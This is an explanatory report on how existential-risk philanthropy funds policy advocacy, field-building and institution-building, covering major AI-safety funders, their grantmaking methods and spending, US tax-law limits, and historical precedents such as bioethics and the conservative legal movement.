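# How existential-risk philanthropy seeks change: policy advocacy, field-building and institution-building

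## What is existential-risk philanthropy, and who pays for it?

Existential-risk philanthropy is private giving meant to lower the chance of human extinction, or of a disaster nearly as irreversible. It has few donors, most of whom made their fortunes in technology. They worry most about advanced artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. They spend much of the money on research posts, training courses, think tanks, advice to governments and, more recently, lobbying and election advertising.

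An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Humanity could survive and still suffer such a loss, for example under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity could recover from it. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one. Funders rarely separate the two kinds of risk when making grants, because the same laboratory rule or AI safety test might prevent either.

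Many of the donors came to the subject through effective altruism, the attempt to find, through evidence and reasoning, how a given amount of money or work can do the most good. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the name to a group of Oxford academics in 2011. Some effective altruists are also longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because future people could vastly outnumber those alive now. Many others are not, and even the field's largest donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had by late 2025 given more to global health than to anything else, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. People can also fear extinction without being longtermists. The staff of Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* describe their work partly as a way to help protect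 "every human being alive today". In this report, "the movement" means the loose network of donors, organisations and researchers who make existential risk their priority, for whatever reason.

Its members pursue three main strategies. Policy advocacy is paid effort to change what governments do, from research and advice to lobbying and election spending. For example, Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that handles most of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving, was an early supporter of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on AI, immigration and science policy. Field-building means paying for the training, jobs, meetings and publications that turn a topic into an established area of work. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project at Stanford that prepared software engineers for careers in AI safety (research and practice meant to keep AI systems from causing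 serious harm). The project became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which now takes around 100 scholars at a time, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Institution-building means founding or enlarging lasting organisations, such as university centres, think tanks and institutes. In 2026, Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, to Resolution, a new research organisation led by the scientist Geoffrey Irving. The strategies overlap a good deal. For example, the Institute for Progress was a new institution when it received the money, and its co-founder Caleb Watney now directs public policy work at the funder that supported it.

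### How the money grew

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded one of the field's first organisations, the Singularity Institute for AI, in 2000. Its original aim was to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI more capable than people at any cognitive task. By 2005 its staff had come to think that such a system might kill everyone, and they began working to prevent that. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Campos and Schiff, a small circle of private donors funded this early work, and the investor Peter Thiel was MIRI's lead donor.

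The sums grew in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a young American non-profit, which used it to fund outside research on AI safety. Tuna and Moskovitz gave the institute $1 million at about the same time. Their grantmaking had grown out of a partnership between their foundation, Good Ventures, and GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities. According to GiveWell (2017), the partnership took the name Open Philanthropy, started funding AI safety in 2015, built up a programme over the following year, and became an independent organisation in June 2017. That year the couple also gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit through their foundation. Most of the early AI grants were smaller and went to training and new research centres. The grantmakers considered these grants highly speculative.

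Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained the change by its growing work with other donors. The organisation had directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, and it wanted to turn its programmes into funds that any large donor could join. Good Ventures remains the main source of its money. Only the FTX Future Fund, which drew on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune and collapsed with it in 2022, ever came close to rivalling Good Ventures.

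### How the funders choose

Coefficient Giving's staff choose causes first and grants afterwards. They compare causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much additional money could achieve). Within a cause, they look for the most expected impact per dollar. Nobody can measure a fall in the probability of a catastrophe the way staff working on lead poisoning can measure lead in people's blood, and Coefficient Giving concedes that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of individual grants is less useful for catastrophic risks. Its staff rely on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking candidate grants, which leaves a great deal to the judgement of individual grantmakers.

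Those grantmakers answer applications and renew old grants, but they increasingly come up with projects themselves. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruiting post by the organisation's AI staff, describes how they identify a gap, find a founder and help the founder start quickly. A new recruit could expect to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year. Approval has become quick, and a typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the investigator. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a $10 million grant that was approved 12 days after the first conversation, towards an institute for mathematicians who might work on AI safety.

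The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, by a more mechanical method called the S-process. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the fund brought in twelve evaluators, or "recommenders", for its 2025 round, across a main track and two smaller ones for fairness and freedom. Each recommender estimates how much good the next dollar would do for each applicant, and how quickly that falls as the grant grows. The calculation then gives out the budget a little at a time, always to the applicant for whom the next dollar looks most valuable. Tallinn makes the final decision, and he publishes his priorities, which include liability laws, data-centre certification and off-switches for AI.

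Grantmakers have disagreed about the two methods. One commenter on the recruiting post, who had served as a temporary recommender, questioned why Coefficient Giving needed scarce specialists if Tallinn's evaluators could place millions of dollars after a month or two of work. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that nearly all the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants respond to applications, whereas designing a missing organisation and finding someone to lead it takes far more time and context. The distinction is fair but not absolute, because in 2024 the fund set up an Initiative Committee that makes grants without waiting for proposals, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

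Longview Philanthropy, which the barrister Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, mainly advises donors. It offers tailored recommendations to people who give more than $1 million a year, and they can give to the recommended organisations directly or through a pooled fund, such as Longview's Frontier AI Fund. Founders Pledge, a charity whose members are mostly entrepreneurs, looks for gaps that the biggest funders leave because their money is too slow, too politically constrained or too closely tied to particular people. Its Patient Philanthropy Fund invests donations and may hold them for decades until a crucial moment comes.

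EA Funds makes relatively small grants. From 2017, its Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, often to individuals or to projects with no other backer. EA Funds is closing that fund in 2026 and replacing it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has full-time staff and typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000 to people starting something new. Its managers expect many of these grants to achieve little and a few to do enough good to justify the rest, an approach known as hits-based giving.

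Unlike the other funders, the Future of Life Institute also campaigns under its own name, through open letters and lobbying. As a funder, it invites proposals on set topics and pays for fellowships. It is also unusually independent financially, because in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave it digital tokens with a paper value of about $665 million.

### How much they give

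Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Across all its causes, including malaria and farm animals, the organisation directed just over $1 billion in 2025.

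The best available numbers for most other funders are estimates. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers eleven of these funders.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | Coefficient Giving; technical safety, security and field-building |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M | about $350M | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*; 2026 doubles the pace of the first half-year |
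| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.9M | $20M–$40M | Survival and Flourishing Fund for 2025, Survival and Flourishing Fund for 2026 |
| Macroscopic Ventures (Swiss non-profit) | $30M | $100M | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M | *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*; a rough estimate |

With the smaller funders included, the digest's figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026. The true sums are somewhat lower because the digest counts some money twice when one funder gives through another. The list also leaves out the Future of Life Institute and Founders Pledge. Coefficient Giving is still clearly the dominant funder, with roughly 70% of the 2025 total.

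All the 2026 figures deserve some caution. A commitment can cover several years (the research group Epoch AI is to receive $68 million over three), so grantees will probably spend well below the headline figures in 2026. Plans also change quickly. In March, Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically this year. By May the staff expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants from Good Ventures' money, and within a few months the technical and field-building work alone was on course to exceed that amount. The hurry is partly due to an expectation that much more money is coming. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts the next wave at $40 billion a year and ties it to two stock-market listings.

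Spending on policy work is harder to estimate. Coefficient Giving's description of its $351 million does not mention policy, which has had its own teams. In July 2026 the organisation split that work in two. Caleb Watney took charge of US AI policy, and Luke Muehlhauser, who had run it until then, kept AI governance and international policy. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) gives no budget for either. The closest thing to a figure comes from its job advertisement, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, for new policy grantmakers who will allocate "tens of millions of dollars per year" and sometimes substantially more.

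The digest puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety funding in 2025 at $400 million, $49 million more than the organisation's own figure. That difference can't be used as an estimate of the policy budget, because the two totals measure different things. The digest adds up published grants from two funds and leaves out an unknown number of unpublished ones, while Coefficient Giving counts its commitments in particular areas of work. The policy teams could spend more or less than $49 million.

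### What US law lets each donor buy

A donor in the United States cannot pay for all three strategies through the same kind of organisation. Most research and training takes place in 501(c)(3) organisations, the tax-code category for charities, and donors can deduct gifts to them from their taxable income. A 501(c)(3) cannot support or oppose candidates, and it can lobby only a little. Charities that opt for a fixed spending test can spend 20 per cent of their first $500,000 on lobbying and a falling share of the rest, up to $1 million a year whatever their size. Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation, so a charity can publish balanced policy research or comment on an agency's draft regulations without using any of its allowance.

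Private foundations such as Good Ventures face stricter lobbying rules than public charities. A penalty tax effectively stops them from lobbying or earmarking grants for it, but they may give a public charity general support, and the charity may then lobby within its own limit.

A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby for its cause without limit. It may also do some election work if this is not its main activity. Its donors get no tax deduction, and it can usually keep their names from the public. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums to help or defeat candidates, as long as it does not contribute to them or coordinate its spending with them. It must disclose its donors, but if one of them is a 501(c)(4), whoever funded that group can stay hidden. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) uses the common term "dark money" for groups that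 spend on elections without disclosing where their money comes from.

So a foundation can directly fund an institute, a fellowship or a policy study, but it can support a bill in Congress only indirectly and must stay out of elections. Coefficient Giving employs most of its US staff through a limited-liability company that is not a 501(c)(3). The company is free of the limits on charities, but the limits on Good Ventures' endowment still apply. Donors who want to influence elections generally use their own or their company's money, which foundation totals don't include. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC that favours AI safety. None of the yearly totals above include that gift.

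## Why do funders expect ideas and institutions to repay the money?

No foundation can match a government's spending or pass a law, so a donor who changes what a government does may achieve far more than the same money could buy directly. Similarly, a modest early gift to a research field or institute can influence what experts study, and what officials hear from them, for decades. Many of these attempts fail, but funders make them because they expect a few successes to be large enough to make up for the failures. They defend that expectation with calculations and historical examples.

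### Looking for problems that others neglect

Coefficient Giving chooses causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. These criteria stand in for the good that one more dollar would do, which its staff cannot observe. That good is roughly the product of three quantities: the value of solving the whole problem (importance), the share of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve (tractability), and the percentage by which one more dollar would increase those resources (neglectedness).

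Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) compares research on cancer, which receives over $80 billion a year, with research on tuberculosis, which receives about $800 million. An extra $8 million would raise tuberculosis funding by 1% and cancer funding by 0.01%. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people but receives about a hundred times as much research funding, so the extra money should go to tuberculosis unless research there is much less likely to succeed.

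That last condition matters because other donors may have examined a neglected problem and concluded that money would not help, rather than overlooked it. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that some causes may be better funded because other donors know something about them. Cari Tuna accepts that a problem can be neglected because it is hard. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford's centre on philanthropy (Stanford PACS), she said that her grantmakers look for capable people, some possibility of gradual progress and a credible theory of change, meaning the stated steps by which a grant is supposed to produce its result.

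Yet Coefficient Giving now gives tractability somewhat less weight than it did in its early years, and importance significantly more. Its staff found they were poor at predicting which problems would remain intractable. They cite the "Yes In My Backyard" (YIMBY) campaign for more housing, which looked close to hopeless when they first funded it and has since won large zoning reforms in California and New York City. One successful campaign is weak evidence for a general rule. Giving tractability less weight is also risky, because human extinction scores so high on importance that almost any project to prevent it can look worthwhile on paper, and tractability is the criterion most likely to rule out a bad one.

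### The case for accepting failure

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, set out the reasoning in a 2016 essay on hits-based giving. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths with another that had a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He considered the two equally good, since each would prevent 500 deaths on average. He was prepared to back work that was more than 90% likely to fail if success would be valuable enough.

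Karnofsky offered several separate reasons to think that risky grants do better on average, since that example doesn't favour risk for its own sake. Some of the most celebrated gifts of the last century looked like poor bets when donors made them. Foundations answer to neither voters nor shareholders, so they can support ideas that governments and companies would find hard to justify. He also compared philanthropy with venture capital, where a handful of investments bring in most of the profit. The comparison is weakest on feedback, because investors eventually learn which companies made money, while donors may not learn which grants worked.

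Karnofsky concluded that a funder looking for rare successes should not insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, because an idea that has both has probably already attracted money. He also wanted few people involved in each decision, because he thought committees tend to choose defensible options over extraordinary ones. He preferred to give strong leaders money with few conditions, and to hold back where another funder was the natural source. He admitted that this approach would look arrogant to outsiders and that there was a real risk it was arrogant. His safeguards were to state doubts openly, study the opposing case and keep to ordinary ethics, including honesty, but these do not test whether the grants work.

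The organisation has since rewritten the essay more cautiously. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* says that staff suspect their estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which can be a reason to choose a safer grant even when a riskier one has a higher estimated value. They expect many grants to perform about as planned, some to achieve nothing and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. They also decline projects when they cannot say what success would look like.

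Funders' worry about optimism matters because small errors multiply. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* explains the method mainly for global health, where staff have developed it furthest. Their unit of value is the benefit of giving one dollar to a person who earns $50,000 a year. A grant should produce at least 2,000 units per dollar, or roughly a year of healthy life for every $50. A near-certain return of 3,000 units per dollar would pass, and so would a 10% chance of 30,000.

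In their worked example, a team wants $350,000 to develop a cheap scanner for lead in paint. Official bodies must validate the scanner, regulators in badly affected countries must use it, and their work must then reduce the lead in paint on sale. The staff estimate a probability for each step and multiply them. They arrive at an expected 0.16% cut in the world's lead burden, worth about 23,000 years of healthy life, or 6,500 units per dollar, which is comfortably above the bar. But if each of the three estimates were twice as high as it should be, the true figure would be an eighth as large, about 800, and the grant would fall below the bar.

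### What the leverage depends on

Some philanthropists have seen governments put public money into the kind of work they funded first. UChicago Crime Lab's *Theory of Change* (2025) describes how the research group and its partners raised $1 million to test Becoming a Man, a programme for young people in Chicago. The group reports that the programme halved violent crime among participants, and that the city's next mayors put $60 million of public spending and donations into similar work. This is the group's account of its own success, and it concedes some uncertainty about how well the programme works at very large scale. Policy funders hope for the same sequence, in which a small private sum pays for evidence or advice and a government then spends far more.

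Funders can estimate a grant's return before they know its outcome. For example, if a $10 million grant for a campaign had a 5% chance of redirecting $1 billion of public spending to a better use, it would redirect $50 million on average, or five times its cost.

| Assumptions in the invented example | Expected public money redirected by the grant | Multiple of the grant's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of success; no change without the grant | $50 million | 5 |
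| 5% chance of success; even chance that the change would have happened anyway | $25 million | 2.5 |
| 0.5% chance of success; no change without the grant | $5 million | 0.5 |
| 0.5% chance of success; even chance that the change would have happened anyway | $2.5 million | 0.25 |

The second row allows for counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. If the government had an even chance of acting anyway, the foundation can claim only half of the expected result. The third row is more troubling. The grant breaks even at a 1% chance of success, but a thoughtful person could guess 5% or 0.5% without making an obvious mistake, so whether the grant seems worthwhile depends on which guess the foundation uses.

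Redirected money is also a poor measure of benefit, because the old use of the $1 billion presumably did some good. If the new use does only 20% more good per dollar than the old one, the gain from success is worth $200 million and the multiple falls from 5 to 1. If it does ten times as much good, the gain is worth $9 billion and the multiple rises to 45. The table also leaves out the possibility that a clumsy campaign could set back its own cause. For work on existential risk, someone must also estimate how far the redirected money would lower the chance of a catastrophe.

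Lasting organisations can improve these odds because they get more than one attempt. A campaign ends when a bill fails, but an institute can keep training people while it waits for the next government. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, argues that early bets compound in this way. The first cohort of the training programme that became MATS had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff.

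Berger also thinks that starting organisations fits awkwardly with his own funder's usual method. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024) describes how staff on the funder's global health side try to equalise marginal returns, so that the last dollar spent in each cause does the same amount of good. According to Berger, many of the best grants did not exist until a grantmaker had recruited a founder or helped to build the organisation, but they were then far above the funder's bar. A grantmaker who only compared applications would never have found them. Berger also warns of the opposite fault, in which funders think they have all the answers and treat grantees almost as subcontractors.

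### What earlier movements achieved

The leverage calculation requires a probability of success, and the obvious source for one is history. In 2016, Karnofsky cited the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped to start the Green Revolution; Katharine McCormick's support for the research behind the contraceptive pill; and the donors who built up the American conservative legal movement. Coefficient Giving's newer version keeps the first two examples but replaces the third with the March of Dimes, the charity that funded Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. Think tanks and university centres have more in common with the conservative legal movement than with the current examples, which are all scientific research that produced something farmers or doctors could use.

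In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance work, looked for closer parallels for the funder. He collected candidates from the organisation's earlier historical work, a reference book on American philanthropy, colleagues' suggestions and his own knowledge. He chose among them mainly by how much a field's early days resembled AI risk research in mid-2016 and whether good sources were available.

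He studied bioethics most thoroughly. American doctors had long been the accepted authorities on medical ethics. From the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised questions that the profession mostly preferred to avoid. Theologians and philosophers took up these questions full-time. The Rockefeller Foundation provided much of the initial money for the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971. Within three years the Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists were ready and shaped important early laws and rulings.

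Bioethicists also took over the teaching of medical ethics. In a 1972 survey, none of the 94 American medical schools that replied required a course in the subject; by 1984, 84% of schools did. Muehlhauser estimates early funding at $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and believes it probably played a major part in transforming the field. He thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly without the money, but admits that this is hard to know. In Europe, medical societies kept control of medical ethics and bioethicists remained marginal. The American donors succeeded where the profession had left a gap, and they might not have done nearly as well if doctors had wanted to keep control. Not everyone agrees that the change was for the better.

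Donors to the conservative legal movement changed their minds about how to fund it. The movement's first public-interest law firms were organised by region and relied on local businessmen, who tended to abandon free-market principles when a subsidy or regulation suited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticised nearly everything the movement had built in the law. He urged donors to organise by issue, move most of the work near Washington, depend less on business and compete over ideas in the universities. He also told them to stop valuing activities just because they were easy to count.

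Many foundations took the advice and by the 1990s had moved their money to groups such as the Federalist Society, a network of conservative law students and lawyers. A separate effort to bring economics into legal scholarship was already doing well when the report appeared. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended economics seminars run by the academic Henry Manne. The political scientist Steven Teles, whose history Muehlhauser relies on, credits the donors with "spread betting combined with feedback and learning". He warns against copying the organisations themselves, because they addressed problems particular to conservatives at that time.

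Neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics, took longer. Friedrich Hayek and a few allies spent decades cultivating academics, journalists and think tanks, and had a programme ready when the economic crises of the 1970s discredited their rivals. Their success may be hard to copy. Muehlhauser suspects that its largest single cause may have been that the ideas benefited big business and wealthy people, who could afford to promote them. Existential-risk funders have no such natural backers, and some of the rules they support would cost AI companies money.

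Environmentalism succeeded without rich beneficiaries, but mainly through many small donors and a good deal of luck. The US law that requires environmental assessments of major federal projects came from Senator Henry Jackson. The large environmental groups had almost no part in passing it and did not at first see how useful it would be. A funder of those groups could easily have claimed undeserved credit for the law.

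The failures are cryonics, which freezes people in the hope of reviving them later, and molecular nanotechnology, a proposal for tiny machines that build objects atom by atom. Advocates of both sought popular attention before they had done much technical work, and they dismissed scientists in neighbouring fields, who shut them out. In one cryonicist's account, which may be biased, cryobiologists changed their societies' rules to exclude people like him and threatened to boycott a supplier of storage vessels. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative largely excluded Eric Drexler, who had founded the field, and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Muehlhauser also raises a simpler explanation, that the ideas may not work, and he is very uncertain whether dismissiveness and early publicity made much difference.

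These histories show how a small group can gain influence, but they are much less useful for estimating how often that happens. Muehlhauser did not choose his cases at random, and because successful movements attract historians, a search that favours good sources will tend to favour success. He read or skimmed more than 50 books, but outside bioethics he worked quickly, and he wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement. He warns that his impressions of the less thoroughly studied cases are even more likely to be mistaken. His finding that the obvious methods (fellowships, conferences, new centres) "often work" is an informed impression, not a success rate suitable for the leverage calculation.

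The cost of success also varies widely. By 2012, the John A. Hartford Foundation had spent $451 million building up American geriatric medicine, more than 20 times the upper estimate for bioethics, before adjusting for inflation. Muehlhauser has little doubt that the money sped up the field's growth, but finds the efficiency of the spending hard to judge.

Karnofsky anticipated the objection that he was picking winners. He replied that his examples did not come from a huge pool, since most of the donors would have been on a short list of prominent philanthropists interested in their subject. This makes pure luck a less likely explanation, but it does not show how many other gifts failed. *How many hits does hits based giving get*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a study of that question.

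Another difficulty is that a funder who expects dangerous AI within a few years cannot wait as long as Hayek did. He set out his strategy in the 1940s and saw its great political victories around 1980. Berger likes the saying that people underestimate what can be done in five or ten years, but he wonders how long that will stay true as AI progress speeds up.

### Why success is hard to judge

Suppose a foundation makes 20 separate grants, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that they all fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so a well-run programme could have no successes through bad luck alone. If the true chance of success was only 0.5%, all 20 would fail about 90% of the time. A funder who initially thought the two rates equally likely and then saw 20 failures should assign a probability of about 72% to the lower one, which is hardly conclusive. At the 5% rate, a funder would need 59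 grants to have a 95% chance of at least one success. These calculations assume the grants succeed or fail independently. If they all depend on Congress being willing to act, they may well fail together.

In that example the foundation can at least recognize a success. Campos and Schiff describe a harder problem. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody could learn from it afterwards. If no catastrophe comes, grantmakers cannot tell whether they prevented one or whether the danger was never as great as they feared. Environmental funders can measure carbon dioxide, water quality or biodiversity, but funders of work on extreme AI risk have to use indirect signs, and their choice of signs depends on what they already believe about AI. Some people in the movement think that safety-minded AI companies reduce the danger, while others think these companies have made it worse by speeding up the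 technology. If a graduate of a grant-funded training program joins one of them, the two groups can disagree about whether the grant succeeded.

A grant's effect is also harder to judge when other people are working toward the same result. Campos and Schiff imagine a researcher, Alice, who wins a grant for a line of work that ten other teams are pursuing. Her papers may be excellent, but the grant has achieved little if the other teams would soon have found the same results. Its effect also depends on what Alice would have done without the money and what another applicant, Bob, would have done with it. Policy grants are similarly hard to assess when several groups, a few officials and a news event all contribute to the same change.

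The movement's best-known argument of this kind concerns Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Critics say that the grant helped the company succeed and so accelerated a dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, or slightly earlier, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy influence over how seriously the company took safety. If the money made little difference to OpenAI's growth, the grant's value depends entirely on that influence, which is just as hard to measure. No later event is likely to settle whether the grant did good or harm. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation central to the movement, closed one of its main programmes because it had similar doubts about its own work.

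Funders mostly cope by setting intermediate goals, such as graduates taking safety jobs or proposals becoming law, and checking whether a grant met them. At Coefficient Giving, grant investigators also forecast the odds of success and track how their forecasts turn out. If about one in 20 of the outcomes they gave a 5% chance happens, their judgement deserves some trust. Tracking forecasts works for questions such as whether an institute will hire ten researchers by next year, but it can't show that hiring them lowers the risk of extinction.

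Retrospective reviews have a similar limit. GiveWell, which works mostly on global health, publishes "lookbacks" on past grants. Its *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) explains that these can show whether a programme cost more per person than expected and whether the charity delivered it as planned, and admits that GiveWell has not always done them as well as it should. A funder of AI policy could also check costs and delivery, but it has no equivalent of the number of people reached. Some failures are still clear. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it supported advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19 and that most of the proposed public funding never came.

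Outside evaluation can help where insiders share the same assumptions, and the Horowitz report shows what a blunt critic can do. Yet Teles also found that the conservative donors did well by staying close to the people they funded and trusting their own judgement over formal measures. Closeness gives grantmakers information they wouldn't get from a questionnaire, but it also makes it harder for them to be impartial. Karnofsky openly accepted that risk because he thought that refusing grants with strong support among his colleagues' friends but little outside their circle would mean missing some of the best opportunities.

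Finding an independent expert can be difficult. Campos and Schiff note that grantmakers rely on external advisers to assess highly specialised proposals, and that some promising areas of AI safety have no more than a few dozen people working in them. An adviser who understands the work will often know the applicant. Readers outside the field have had less information since August 2017, when Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about its staff's personal relationships with the organisations it worked with.

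## What does the movement believe about institutions?

Donors who pay to change what governments or universities do usually have some idea of why those institutions have not already changed. If politicians ignore extreme risks because nobody rewards them for acting, it makes sense to fund advocacy, or rules that make officials look further ahead. If institutions fail in predictable ways, capable outsiders may do better by building their own. Some funders do not ask why institutions fail and simply compare individual projects, while others think better government is worth paying for in itself. One grantmaker can hold several of these views, but they lead to different grants.

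### Why governments might neglect extreme risks

In economics, a public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for anyone else. Protection from extinction is about as pure an example as exists, so everyone has a reason to let somebody else pay. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter for a collection on longtermism, Shulman and Thornley observe that many people would benefit from a safer world but that it is in few people's interest to work for one. Campaigners bear much of the burden themselves, while nearly all of the benefit goes to other people.

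Countries face the same temptation. Shulman and Thornley estimate, on cautious assumptions, that cutting the chance of a global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point over a decade is worth about $646 billion to Americans. If the cut cost $1 trillion, the United States would lose by paying for it alone, but a group of countries could all gain by sharing the cost.

Future people have the most to lose from extinction, and they cannot vote, lobby or sue. Advocates told John Bliss, for his 2024 study of lawyers in the movement, *Existential Advocacy*, about politicians who work on a 24-hour cycle and think of next year as the long term. One frustrated advocate guessed that 99.5% of policymakers do not seriously believe humans could go extinct within a century. *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021), a book of essays from Longview Philanthropy, also attributes short-term thinking to uncertainty,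 bias and time inconsistency, where people make a sensible long-term plan and abandon it when it requires a sacrifice.

Shulman and Thornley conclude that people willing to make sacrifices for others should use their time and money to draw attention to catastrophes and get them onto the political agenda. But a lack of voter demand cannot fully explain which risks governments neglect. NASA, for example, has a programme that looks for asteroids on course to hit the Earth, even though protection from asteroids has no more of a constituency than protection from engineered pandemics. An advocate would want to know how such exceptions came about.

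### Whether outsiders can do better

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more pessimistic about institutions in general. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he asked when an amateur can reasonably believe that a whole profession is getting something wrong. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Yudkowsky calls one inadequate if it leaves large, affordable benefits unclaimed.

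Yudkowsky gives three main reasons why this happens. The people who make a decision may gain nothing from making it well. The people who know better may be unable to prove it to those who could act. Or a bad arrangement may survive because everyone would have to abandon it at the same time. One of his examples is an intravenous feed based on soybean oil. American hospitals kept giving it to some sick infants even though it could fatally damage their livers and a fish-oil alternative existed in Europe. Another example is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy some economists thought was far too tight. Yudkowsky sided with them, even though the bank's governors had better credentials than he did, because the governors had little personal stake in being right.

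Yudkowsky argues that a critic can see that a hospital system is failing and be powerless to fix it, just as someone can be right that houses are overpriced and have no practical way to profit when prices fall. Outsiders have more opportunity where they can act without the institution's permission. For example, when standard light boxes did not relieve his partner's winter depression, Yudkowsky found no trial of much brighter light, so he filled their home with bulbs. He reports that it seemed to work.

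For a donor, this reasoning favours independent organisations over attempts to persuade established ones. Yudkowsky had followed it when he set up an institute outside the universities. He could tell within weeks whether the bulbs helped one person, though even that experiment had no control. But a donor who founds an institute because the universities have neglected extinction risk may never learn whether the universities had a good reason.

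### Funding the next best project

A grantmaker can also leave institutions as they are and ask what the next dollar would achieve. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, popularised this approach in *Doing Good Better* (2015). He encourages readers to ask whether a problem is neglected, how likely success is and what would have happened otherwise. Grantmakers who follow this approach take a government's present behaviour as given, much like the price of mosquito nets.

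At first this led people away from institutions. According to Bliss, law students interested in effective altruism used to hear that they should take highly paid jobs and give the money away. One interviewee summed up the attitude as "litigation is useless, law is useless". But the method doesn't require that conclusion. The Legal Priorities Project, the group at the centre of Bliss's study, first concentrated on engineered pandemics, partly because lawsuits over unsafe laboratories looked feasible. Its staff thought AI was just as important but harder to influence. They moved towards AI once governments started to regulate it.

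The approach works less well when projects depend on each other. Suppose a reform needs a think tank to draft it, lawyers to defend it and organisers to find support, at $1 million each. If each group applies to a different funder, and each funder assumes that the other two applications will fail, all three funders will refuse, even if the reform is worth $50 million. MacAskill's remedy is a "portfolio approach", in which people ask what the whole community of donors should do together. That is sensible, but someone has to coordinate the donors, and where one funder provides most of a field's money, that funder can do so most easily.

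### Better government as a goal

In a 2017 profile by Jess Whittlestone, the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours treated better decision-making in institutions as a cause in its own right. Whittlestone argued that governments will face crises nobody has predicted, so improving how officials weigh evidence could help with many problems at once. She pointed to Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, in which some people predicted world events much better than others, and training and teamwork improved accuracy. An agency could adopt such methods without sharing the movement's views on extinction risk.

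Caleb Watney made a broader version of the claim in July 2026, when he took charge of US public policy work at Coefficient Giving. He wrote that almost every policy goal, whether in AI, housing, energy or science, "runs through wiser, more capable institutions". He added that many of the institutions AI will require do not exist yet, and that philanthropists can help by having well-tested ideas and thoughtful people ready. His job also spans several of these areas, as he oversees both US AI policy and the Abundance & Growth Fund, which backs work on economic growth and scientific progress.

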